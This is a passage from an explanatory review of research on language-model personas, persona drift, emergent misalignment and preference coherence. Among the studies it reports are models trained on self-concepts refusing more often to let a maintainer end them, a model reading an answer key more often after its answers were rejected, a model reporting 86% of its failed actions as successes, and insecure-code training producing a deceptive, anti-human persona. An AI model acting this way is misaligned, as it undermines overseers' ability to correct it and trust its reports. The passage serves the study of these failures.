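Ortega and colleagues also show how the fault can stop an agent from changing course. They consider a gambling machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best. In one run it pulled the third arm 19 times out of 20, won only five times, and never tried the best arm.

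If the model wrongly counts its own pulls as an expert's, it becomes more confident in an arm each time the arm fails. An expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm if it is the best one, so the pull multiplies the odds in favour of that arm by 6. A pull that wins nothing should divide those odds by 3, because the best arm fails 25% of the time and the others fail 75%. Together, these changes double the odds. If the model treats its pulls as interventions, only the division by 3 remains, and it soon tries another arm. In all three runs that Ortega and colleagues printed for the version with interventions, the model ended up mostly on the best arm.

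The fault is small when the model has most of the information the expert used. If the stock trader had used only public prices, and the records included them, the model could have learned her rule.

### Planning for a less competent successor

Douglas and colleagues noticed that the hidden fact could be the agent's identity. They call the result predictor-policy incoherence. A simulated agent acts as if a less competent agent will make its later moves, even when that is false.

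One example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random, and someone then asks it to play as a winner would. Technically, this means conditioning on a win, so the model chooses each card with the probability that a winning player in its data chose it. Half of the random players start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more. Half start with a heart, and half of those win. So

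P(diamond first and win) = ½ × ¼ = ⅛,

P(heart first and win) = ½ × ½ = ¼,

P(diamond first | win) = ⅛ / (⅛ + ¼) = ⅓.

The model starts with a heart two times out of three, and most winners did start that way. But if it had started with a diamond, it would have played two more diamonds and won, because every winner who started with a diamond did that. Starting with a heart, the safe choice, only makes sense for a player who can't rely on their next two moves.

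This supports a modest version of premise 2. In the card game, the other personalities interfere with a plan even though they never take over, because the model's first move reflects how badly most of them would have followed it up. The effect is largest for plans that need several good moves in a row and earn no reward if one is missing.

A prompt can reduce the problem if it makes a competent author more likely. Suppose some players in the data are experts who always play three diamonds. Once they make up more than one player in nine, a diamond becomes the model's more likely first card. If half the players are experts, the probability of a diamond is 82%. Prompting helps less when the data contains few competent players or when nothing in the text distinguishes them from the others.

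### Training on the model's own games

The more general remedy is to let the model play, train it again on its own games, and once more ask it to play as a winner would. After a first diamond the model now always wins, and after a first heart it still wins half the time. Its new data therefore gives a more favourable picture of starting with a diamond. Each round of re-training doubles the odds of that first card:

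| Player | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning | Incoherence at the first card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.057 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.059 |
| After one re-training | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.057 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.044 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.028 |

The last column uses the definition of incoherence that Douglas and colleagues give. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action *a* in each situation *s*. Let *G*(π) be the policy that results from conditioning π on winning:

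*G*(π)(*a* | *s*) = P_π(*a* | *s*, win).

The incoherence of π measures how far this differs from π itself, added up over all situations:

κ(π) = Σₛ *D*_KL(*G*(π)(· | *s*) ‖ π(· | *s*)).

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution, *P*, differs from another, *Q*. It is the sum of *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*Q*(*a*)) over all actions *a*, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If conditioning on a win would change an agent's choices, the agent was not already choosing as a winner would, and its incoherence is above zero.

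Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated re-training removes the incoherence in the limit. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The task starts from a fixed situation and has a finite number of steps, situations and actions.
- What happens next may involve chance, but it depends only on the current situation and action.
- The agent either gets the reward or doesn't, depending only on the final situation and action.
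- The first policy, π₀, gives every action some probability in every situation.

Let π₁ = *G*(π₀), π₂ = *G*(π₁), and so on. Then there is an optimal policy π* such that *D*_KL(π* ‖ πₖ) and κ(πₖ) both approach 0 as *k* grows.

The proof is easiest to follow for a task with a single choice. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success and then rescales, so after *k* rounds

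πₖ(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × P(win | *a*)ᵏ.

If one action wins 90% of the time and another 60%, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by 1.5, and ten rounds multiply them by about 58. For longer tasks, the argument starts from the last step, where choices improve first. Earlier choices then improve because good play follows them.

The theorem does not cover speed, and it assumes that the model learns the exact probabilities each time, which is a strong assumption when the best action is very rare. If the better action in the last example started with a probability of one in a billion, in theory it would overtake the other after 52 rounds. In practice, a few thousand games would almost certainly not contain it, so the model could never learn that it worked.

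### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested auto-suggestive delusion with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. The correct settings for ten switches were the same in every game, and those for the other five were random. They trained a small neural network on games played by experts who knew the full code, so it learned that the lock opens once an expert has set the last few switches. The network then had to open locks without being given the code.

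The researchers also used a Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the network's predicted chance of success with the true chance. The divergence was 1.3863, the same as for a prediction of certain success when the true chance is one in four. After the network was trained further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, the divergence fell to 0.1773.

However, re-training hardly improved the network's success rate at opening locks, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. There was limited room for improvement without a longer search. If an agent sets the ten known switches correctly and flips each of the other five switches once, it tries only six of the 32 combinations of those five, or 19%. Re-training mainly improved the network's predictions of when it would fail. This is useful for planning, because an agent that can detect that its attempt may have failed has a reason to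 try again. The experts' data was still valuable, because a network trained only on random attempts opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

The test of predictor-policy incoherence used tic-tac-toe. The researchers trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice on its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.7125 to 0.8225 after the first retraining and 0.8325 after the second. Its score when it moved second also rose, from 0.615 to 0.6825, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining.

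The measured incoherence did not fall steadily as the network improved. When the network moved first, the measure went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. When it moved second, the measure fell from 6.06 to 5.68 overall. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit, so this result doesn't contradict it. In the card game, too, incoherence at the first card rises slightly before it falls, even though the player is winning more often. But the network's results don't show whether it improved because it became more coherent or because it got ordinary practice against a weak opponent.

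### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger model or a larger dataset would not fix either fault, because both occur even in a model that predicts its data perfectly. A million more of the stock trader's records would still all end in a profit, and most winners among a million more random card players would still start with a heart. Training the model on its own actions adds the missing cases, namely purchases that lose money and players who always follow one diamond with two more.

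This works even if the model lacks the expert's hidden information. Ortega and colleagues' proposed training method required an expert who knew the hidden facts and could say what to do after each of the model's actions. Douglas and colleagues need only the outcome of each attempt, which is often much easier to get. Developers usually train on such outcomes with reinforcement learning, which they already use in post-training.

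Learning from an informed teacher can bring back a version of the problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a model learns from a teacher that has seen the correct answer. Such a teacher passes on some real understanding, but also shortcuts that work only for someone who already knows the answer. One remedy is to show the teacher the answer without the question, see what it would recommend, and remove that part from its guidance.

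Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could also deliberately leave the faults in, to limit what a powerful predictor can do as an agent. This would give premise 2 a practical use, since a model that avoids plans with several critical steps is less able to carry out a dangerous one, though it would also be worse at many useful tasks.

### Evidence from larger models

The padlock and tic-tac-toe networks were tiny, and both tasks had clear rules and results. Douglas and colleagues named full-scale language models as the next step. Later experiments on such models have tested related effects but have not isolated either fault.

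*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examined agents that predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. Over 1,590 decisions, showing three models the true results raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while having them predict the results changed it by between −1.2 and +0.1 points. The smallest model also reported 86% of its failed actions as successful. A model that has learned mostly from people whose actions worked would be expected to make this mistake, but a weak model could also make it for other reasons.

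Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test so far in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the simple job of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total over many turns. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in the history still affected even models with more than 200 billion parameters.

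Persona inference would produce this effect, since a history full of mistakes suggests a careless author. Sinha and colleagues describe it as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. The character that started the job may have had a good plan, but each mistake makes the next step less likely to come from a character that can follow it.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This fits the prediction that training on a model's own actions removes the fault, but Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have avoided the errors by working out each new answer without using the earlier ones. The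 second explanation has some support, because removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that did not reason first. A cleaner test would compare a reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning on a task that requires it to use its earlier answers.

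## How stable the personas of later models are

Premise 1 of the 7ujun argument, that a language model switches among many personalities, was a fair description of GPT-3 given a prompt that contained little detail. Post-training gives later models a default character, usually a helpful assistant, and a company that wants a different character describes it in the prompt. Later models could therefore drift from the default character or lose an assigned one. The evidence that they lose assigned characters is much stronger.

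### How post-training favours one character

To make an assistant, a developer gives a base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". At first the model only predicts what such an assistant would say. Post-training then makes helpful and accurate replies more probable.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this leaves the basic process intact. Building on the simulator idea, they say that a base model can already simulate many characters, and that post-training picks one and refines it. To predict the effect of training on a particular reply, they ask what sort of character would have given it, and expect the model to become more like that character.

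In terms of Bayes' rule, post-training raises the prior probability of the assistant. In the earlier example of Bing's chatbot, each exchange doubled the probability of a rejected lover relative to the helpful assistant, and the two became equally probable after about ten exchanges. If post-training makes the assistant another 1,000 times as probable at the start, that takes about twenty exchanges. On these assumptions, a strong default delays a switch but doesn't rule it out.

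Later models still contain characters other than the assistant. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a data file for a programming notebook, rather than replying as the assistant. GPT-3 might have done much the same.

Another of their experiments suggests that the preferences of the default character, the assistant, can also affect text the model writes as the user. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks, a probability problem for heads and a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model behind Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two results about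 equal probability.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant accounts for everything a post-trained model does. One possibility they describe is a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use. If a developer trained a model to keep users talking, this mechanism might select whichever persona held a given user's attention, even if none of the personas aimed to keep users talking. Persona-switching would then serve a goal instead of obstructing it. This case is hypothetical, and they report that outside chat transcripts, post-trained models typically show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. But because such a mechanism is possible, observing frequent switching would not prove that a system has no goal.

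### How researchers measure a trait inside a model

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to traits. The further the point lies in one of these directions, the more the model's output shows that trait.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a general method for finding these directions, which they called persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin report that they used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making things up) and four other traits. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

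1. Prompt the model to show the trait, and separately prompt it to suppress the trait.
2. Record the activations while it answers questions under each kind of prompt.
3. Average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.

If *h* stands for the activations, the persona vector is

*v* = mean(*h* | trait shown) − mean(*h* | trait suppressed).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the model's current activations lie along the vector *v*. They can also change the trait without retraining by adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

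Steering along an "evil" vector makes a model give malicious answers on many unrelated subjects, and steering the other way suppresses them. Beckmann and Butlin note that steering works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. This suggests that the trait affects how the model arrives at an answer, not just how it words one. Prompts, examples in the conversation and further training can all move a model along the same vectors. The vectors also tend to shift together during training, so a change in one trait can change others.

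### The assistant axis

Each persona vector measures one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters in general. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers. Another model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. In all three models, the direction in which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was near the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's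 average activations minus the average over the roles.

The axis partly predates post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the completions more often described helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. This supports the persona selection account, because it suggests that post-training built the assistant from characters the model could already imitate.

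To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers had a stronger model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. So the model's position depended mostly on what the user had just asked, which doesn't fit the steady build-up in the Bing example. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen answered unethical questions at first, but after enough ordinary requests for explanations it moved back into the assistant's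 range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The history still matters indirectly, because a user's latest message usually follows from the earlier ones.

Moving away from the assistant persona makes harmful answers more likely. Without a special prompt, the models gave harmful answers to 0.5–4.5% of dangerous questions. When the prompt told them to play a character who would cooperate, the rate rose to 65–89%. In a separate test, the model's position on the axis after one turn correlated only moderately (0.39–0.52) with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn. The choice of role explains part of the remaining variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

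Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place, with a method they call activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the model's position is 8, the formula changes nothing, but if it is 2, the formula adds 3*v*, which raises the position to 5.

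Capping Qwen and Llama in this way reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, and their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Capping also improved Llama's response to a simulated user who had grown attached to it and then spoke of leaving the world behind. The original model's reply endorsed the idea, while the capped model's reply identified signs of serious distress.

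Since a small change to the activations can keep these models in the assistant persona, their drift looks like a fault that developers could reduce. But none of the three was a frontier model or reasoned before answering, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

### Assigned characters over a hundred rounds

An early study by Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises their explanation that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. A 200-token character description makes up half of a 400-token text but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Attention, the mechanism through which a model uses earlier text, isn't necessarily divided in these proportions, but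 the description does compete with more text for it.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested much longer conversations, of over 100 rounds each. They assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about itself. In the other half, the user made practical requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, to compare a model's answers at the start with those after 100 rounds.

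The characters faded as the conversations went on, even though their descriptions stayed in the prompt and the conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows. The models became worse at showing knowledge of the character, matching its style and staying in character, especially when the user made practical requests. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the same model's default ones had fallen by 41%.

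The models drifted towards their default persona rather than picking up new characters at random. At first, the assigned characters were more willing than the default assistant to answer dangerous questions, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on. At the start of an interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, described how to hurt someone as much as possible, but after 102 rounds it refused.

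Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models lost less of the character, although even the largest lost some. *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), however, reports that larger models drifted more in conversations of 36 turns. In that study, models talked to each other, so a change in one speaker could cause a change in the other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave every model the same user messages, which makes their result the better guide to conversations with people.

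### When the description disappears

A fault in an always-on agent called Paul showed how much an assigned character can depend on its description. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received periodic automatic messages telling it to check for work. In February 2026 it answered its user's greeting as though the message were meant for someone else called Paul. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the problem to the software around the model, which supplied Paul's description only on the first turn. On later turns the model could still see the whole conversation but not the description.

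When the software supplied the description on every turn, none of 20 test sessions failed. When it supplied the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 failed in at least one way, for instance because the agent treated Paul as somebody else. One automatic message was enough to cause failure, and fifteen did not make it more likely, contrary to Fraile Navarro's initial suspicion that repeated messages gradually weakened the character. Even without the description, the agent stayed in character in all 20 sessions that came right after a conversation in which it spoke to a person as Paul.

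Users could easily miss the change, because in 13 of the 37 failed sessions the agent went back to normal conversation after the user corrected it. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered whom he was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, and the rest identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul. Restoring the description brought Paul back every time Fraile Navarro tried it, including in five sessions where the agent had already begun to treat Paul as somebody else.

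These experiments used a single agent and model, but their comparison is unusually clean. In one case, a change of character did spoil a task, when an agent that failed to recover decided that the user's conversation with Paul was "not for me" and ignored it. The record of Paul's earlier conversation was still there, but the new character did not treat it as its own. Sending the description every time fixed this, and the makers of the agent software have since made that the default.

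### The default character in long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the default assistant persona survives long programming work. They collected 57 real coding-agent sessions. They copied a session up to a certain point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the original session was unaffected. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of similar length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3, with 3 for the cautious manner of an assistant that says it has no preferences. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless text minus the average score after the real session.

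They gave 23 models the text of one session, which contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.3 in 17 of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, scored 2.23 after meaningless text and 1.40 after the session. A small gap doesn't always mean that a model kept to the cautious manner. Claude Opus 4.1 had almost no gap, but it scored only about 0.9 in both conditions, so it was already expressing preferences without the session.

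The change appeared by the first measurement and did not grow afterwards. Coding agents often replace the older part of a long session with a summary, and this made almost no difference on average over 169 such events. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect to the model's own session. These results suggest that the model responds quickly to the kind of text in its context, rather than gradually losing its character over thousands of steps. The session came from a Claude agent, so the other models may have been picking up Claude's way of talking.

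Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap (1.20), GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between. By this measure, newer models are not uniformly more stable. But a model scores as more stable if it denies having preferences, and a developer may want an assistant that can name a favourite language. The models continued to answer questions about their name and identity much as before.

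The drift also did little harm to the work, though some models ignored a simple instruction about format or wrote much longer answers when they weren't using tools. When the models continued the same programming task, the file names and error messages in the real session helped them choose the right details for their next action. A 78-token reminder brought nearly all the models back to the cautious manner. This is not surprising, because the reminder told them they had no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer that scores well on the test.

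### Whether personality tests mean anything here

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also measured the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and conscientiousness. Psychologists developed these traits to describe people, and a person's score helps predict how they behave outside the test. A model may produce a conscientious answer only because the question resembles ones in its training text. If so, a change in its score could reflect the wording of the test more than a change in how it would act.

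This objection is serious against a claim that a model is, for example, highly conscientious, but it matters less for the finding that characters fade towards the default. The researchers used interview questions and had another model rate the replies, so the test didn't rely on models rating themselves. More importantly, word patterns and refusals of dangerous requests, which can be counted without any theory of personality, moved in the same direction as the Big Five scores.

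Ratings by other models are another weak point. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, their main judge found an average gap of 0.165. Five different judges disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero, and combining their scores left a gap of about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more than others. Small average drifts in these studies are therefore poor evidence, but a scoring fault would not easily explain an agent that stops answering to its name.

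### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Further training can change a model's character much more thoroughly than a conversation does. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model then answered unrelated questions with violent recommendations, deceptive advice and anti-human opinions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did none of this.

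The persona selection account's explanation for this is that someone who quietly puts security flaws into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious character more probable. As evidence, Marks and colleagues point out that if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the same code no longer suggests malice, and training on it no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. They also describe a harmless case in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

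A team led by a different Wang (2025) broke GPT-4o's activations down into simpler features and looked for those that had changed in the misaligned versions. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment was one they called "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the training had apparently strengthened a character that the model already knew how to imitate.

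This kind of instability is no reason to think the model is safe. The altered model did not give bad answers every time, so its original character was not fully replaced. But the same malicious character kept appearing across unrelated subjects, and pursuing a plan requires that kind of persistence.

### Training a model to say what it is

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) changed what a model means by "I", a narrower part of the character. They trained five open models on five different answers: the model's weights (the stored numbers that define it), the running instance, its whole model family, its goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would cease to exist. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

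The models then made multiple-choice decisions. In one, a maintainer proposed to end the thing the model had learned to call "I". In others, the model had to decide whether an identical copy could replace that thing, whether to approve a further copy with no practical benefit, and how to set up a more capable successor. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Change in refusing to let it end | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Approves an extra copy of itself | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
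|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| Weights | +45 points | 74% | 53% | 11% |
| Running instance | +52 points | 11% | 24% | 10% |
| Model family | +27 points | 74% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | +8 points | 95% | 43% | 44% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 84% | 45% | 43% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to let the maintainer end something other than what they had learned to call "I", so they had not simply become more resistant in general. Their choices also fit the definitions of "I" they had learned. The version that identified with its preferences accepted an identical replacement 84% of the time but an unrelated one only 13% of the time, because only the identical system would share its preferences.

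Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and their models made choices in imaginary situations without acting on them. Even so, a few statements of fact changed a wide range of choices in a consistent direction. This matters for plans that last longer than one run because, by Korsgaard's standard, a series of characters can act as one agent if each treats the previous one's decisions as its own. A model that counts its copies as itself might be more ready to do that, although Hao and Ho didn't test whether it would continue a copy's plan.

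### What has changed since GPT-3

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several of these drift studies as evidence that current models do not keep stable personas over long interactions. The claim is fair for assigned characters but too strong for the default persona. In coding sessions with thousands of steps, models changed their tone and more readily named a favourite language, but they still identified themselves as the same assistant and continued the task.

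The experiments show that characters last far longer than they did in 2022, when GPT-3 could contradict its own narrator within three sentences. Later models keep an assigned character recognisable for dozens of rounds before it fades, and can keep it longer if the conversation is about the character. Because the researchers chose the conditions, the experiments don't measure how often models switch characters in everyday use.

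Later models also change persona for different reasons. GPT-3 could change character because of an unlucky random draw or because its opening lines had dropped out of the context window. Later models change mainly when a user pushes them towards another role, when a conversation becomes emotional or turns to the model's own nature, when software leaves out the persona description, or when further training alters the default. Repeated failure may also cause bad behaviour, though perhaps not a new persona. Jhaveri and colleagues found that simply rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made it more likely to break rules, and that it read an answer key 38 percentage points more often.

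When a later model loses an assigned character, it usually returns to its default assistant character. In the formula for a plan's survival, *c* was the probability that a new character continues the plan. It is high for a plan to repair software, which the assistant will probably continue, and low for a crime planned by a villain in a role-play, which the assistant may well refuse to continue. Persona-switching therefore gives some protection against harmful plans that depend on an assigned character. It gives much less if the default character itself has harmful aims, and emergent misalignment shows that developers can produce such a character by accident.

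## Whether models' preferences fit together

A model can keep one character throughout a task and still have incoherent preferences, making choices that no single ranking of outcomes can explain. The drift experiments did not test for this.

### Rankings and utility functions

In decision theory, an agent's preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes *x* and *y*, it prefers *x*, prefers *y*, or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. If an agent's preferences over a list of outcomes meet both conditions, each outcome can have a number, called its utility, such that

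*U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) exactly when the agent prefers *x* to *y*.

Only the order of the numbers matters here. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water describe the same ranking as 100, 5 and 0. The sizes start to matter when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble *L* at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

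*U*(*L*) = Σₒ P(*o*) *U*(*o*).

If tea, coffee and water have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, a coin flip between tea and water has the same expected utility as coffee, but if the utilities are 100, 5 and 0, it has ten times as much.

The drinker who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea has no such utility function, because tea would need a higher utility than itself. Say this drinker starts with a cup of tea and $10, and will pay 10 cents to exchange any drink for one it prefers. In what philosophers call a money pump, a trader swaps the tea for water, the water for coffee, and the coffee for tea, and collects 10 cents each time. The drinker has its tea back but only $9.70. After 33 rounds, it has the tea and 10 cents.

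### Whether a capable agent must avoid such losses

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to remove inconsistencies of this kind, because inconsistency wastes resources that a system could use for its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that if an agent never makes choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, we can describe it as having consistent probabilities and utilities. If they are right, capable systems will outgrow incoherent preferences and become the single-minded planners that the 7ujun interviewee did not expect.

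Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, a utility function could assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which a robot twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. A robot that only twitches would maximise this function perfectly, but it has no goal in any useful sense. The drinker's behaviour also fits a utility function, since the drinker may value a long series of trades. A utility function only helps to predict behaviour if we restrict what it can be about, for instance to which drink the agent ends up with and how much money it has left.

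In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley made a different objection to the argument, pointing out that an agent with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. Suppose an agent has no preference between a trip to Oslo and a trip to Rome with $10 of spending money. It is not indifferent either, because taking away the $10 doesn't make it prefer Oslo. If the agent starts with Rome and the $10, a trader could offer to swap them for Oslo, and then to swap Oslo for Rome without the $10. An agent that accepted both offers would lose $10.

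The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up Rome with $10, so it refuses Rome without the $10 and goes to Oslo. The rule also protects the drinker. After paying 10 cents to swap tea for water, the drinker refuses the coffee because it prefers the tea it gave up. It loses only those 10 cents and ends up with a drink it prefers to the original one.

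These replies are consistent with a narrower claim, that an agent with circular preferences loses money if it cares about the money, considers each trade on its own, and is offered the right trades. But an agent can avoid such losses without a complete ranking of all outcomes, since a good memory and one rule are enough. Having a complete ranking also doesn't show that an agent is pursuing anything dangerous. These arguments don't settle whether selection by training and markets will remove inconsistencies that cause losses.

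### Forced choices between outcomes

Experiments can show whether a model's choices fit one ranking of a fixed list of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers gave the models two descriptions at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

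They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are ½ and the averages differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

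The researchers tested the fitted function against the model's actual choices, and it would have failed if those choices had been circular. The function fit larger models better. The researchers also measured how often a model's choices among three outcomes formed a circle. Coin flips would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time.

The utilities also predicted some choices in other formats. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rankings changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, or put the questions after long software-engineering logs, although Ding and colleagues found that long coding sessions can change how a model talks.

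Mazeika and colleagues average each model's choices over the two orders in which a pair of outcomes can be shown, which makes the models look more consistent. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome the letter stands for, and averaging counts this as indifference. There is some evidence for treating it this way, since doing so makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices. But an agent that picks this way could choose differently in practice because of the order in which it saw its options. Forced choices also can't separate indifference from the missing preferences that Thornley described, since the model has to pick a letter in both cases.

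The consistent ranking belongs to the default persona, and the same model can take on other personas whose aims differ widely. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician, its utilities changed with the politician. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13.

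### Ladders with seven steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices shows much about a model's values. If a model prefers *A* to *B* because of some feature of *A*, it should also prefer a version of *A* with more of that feature. They tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases in this way.

They started with the 510 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and removed those with no feature whose quality they could vary. For each remaining outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse versions and three better ones, making a seven-tier ladder with the original in the middle. An outcome about a generator, for example, could range from a very poor generator to an excellent one. The researchers revised some ladders by hand, used GPT-5.5 to check that each tier was better than the one below, and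 kept 100 ladders.

They then compared every tier with the same 30 statements from other subjects, 20 times each. A tier's win rate is the share of those 20 trials in which the model chose it over the statement. For each ladder and statement, the seven win rates form a curve, which passes if it never falls:

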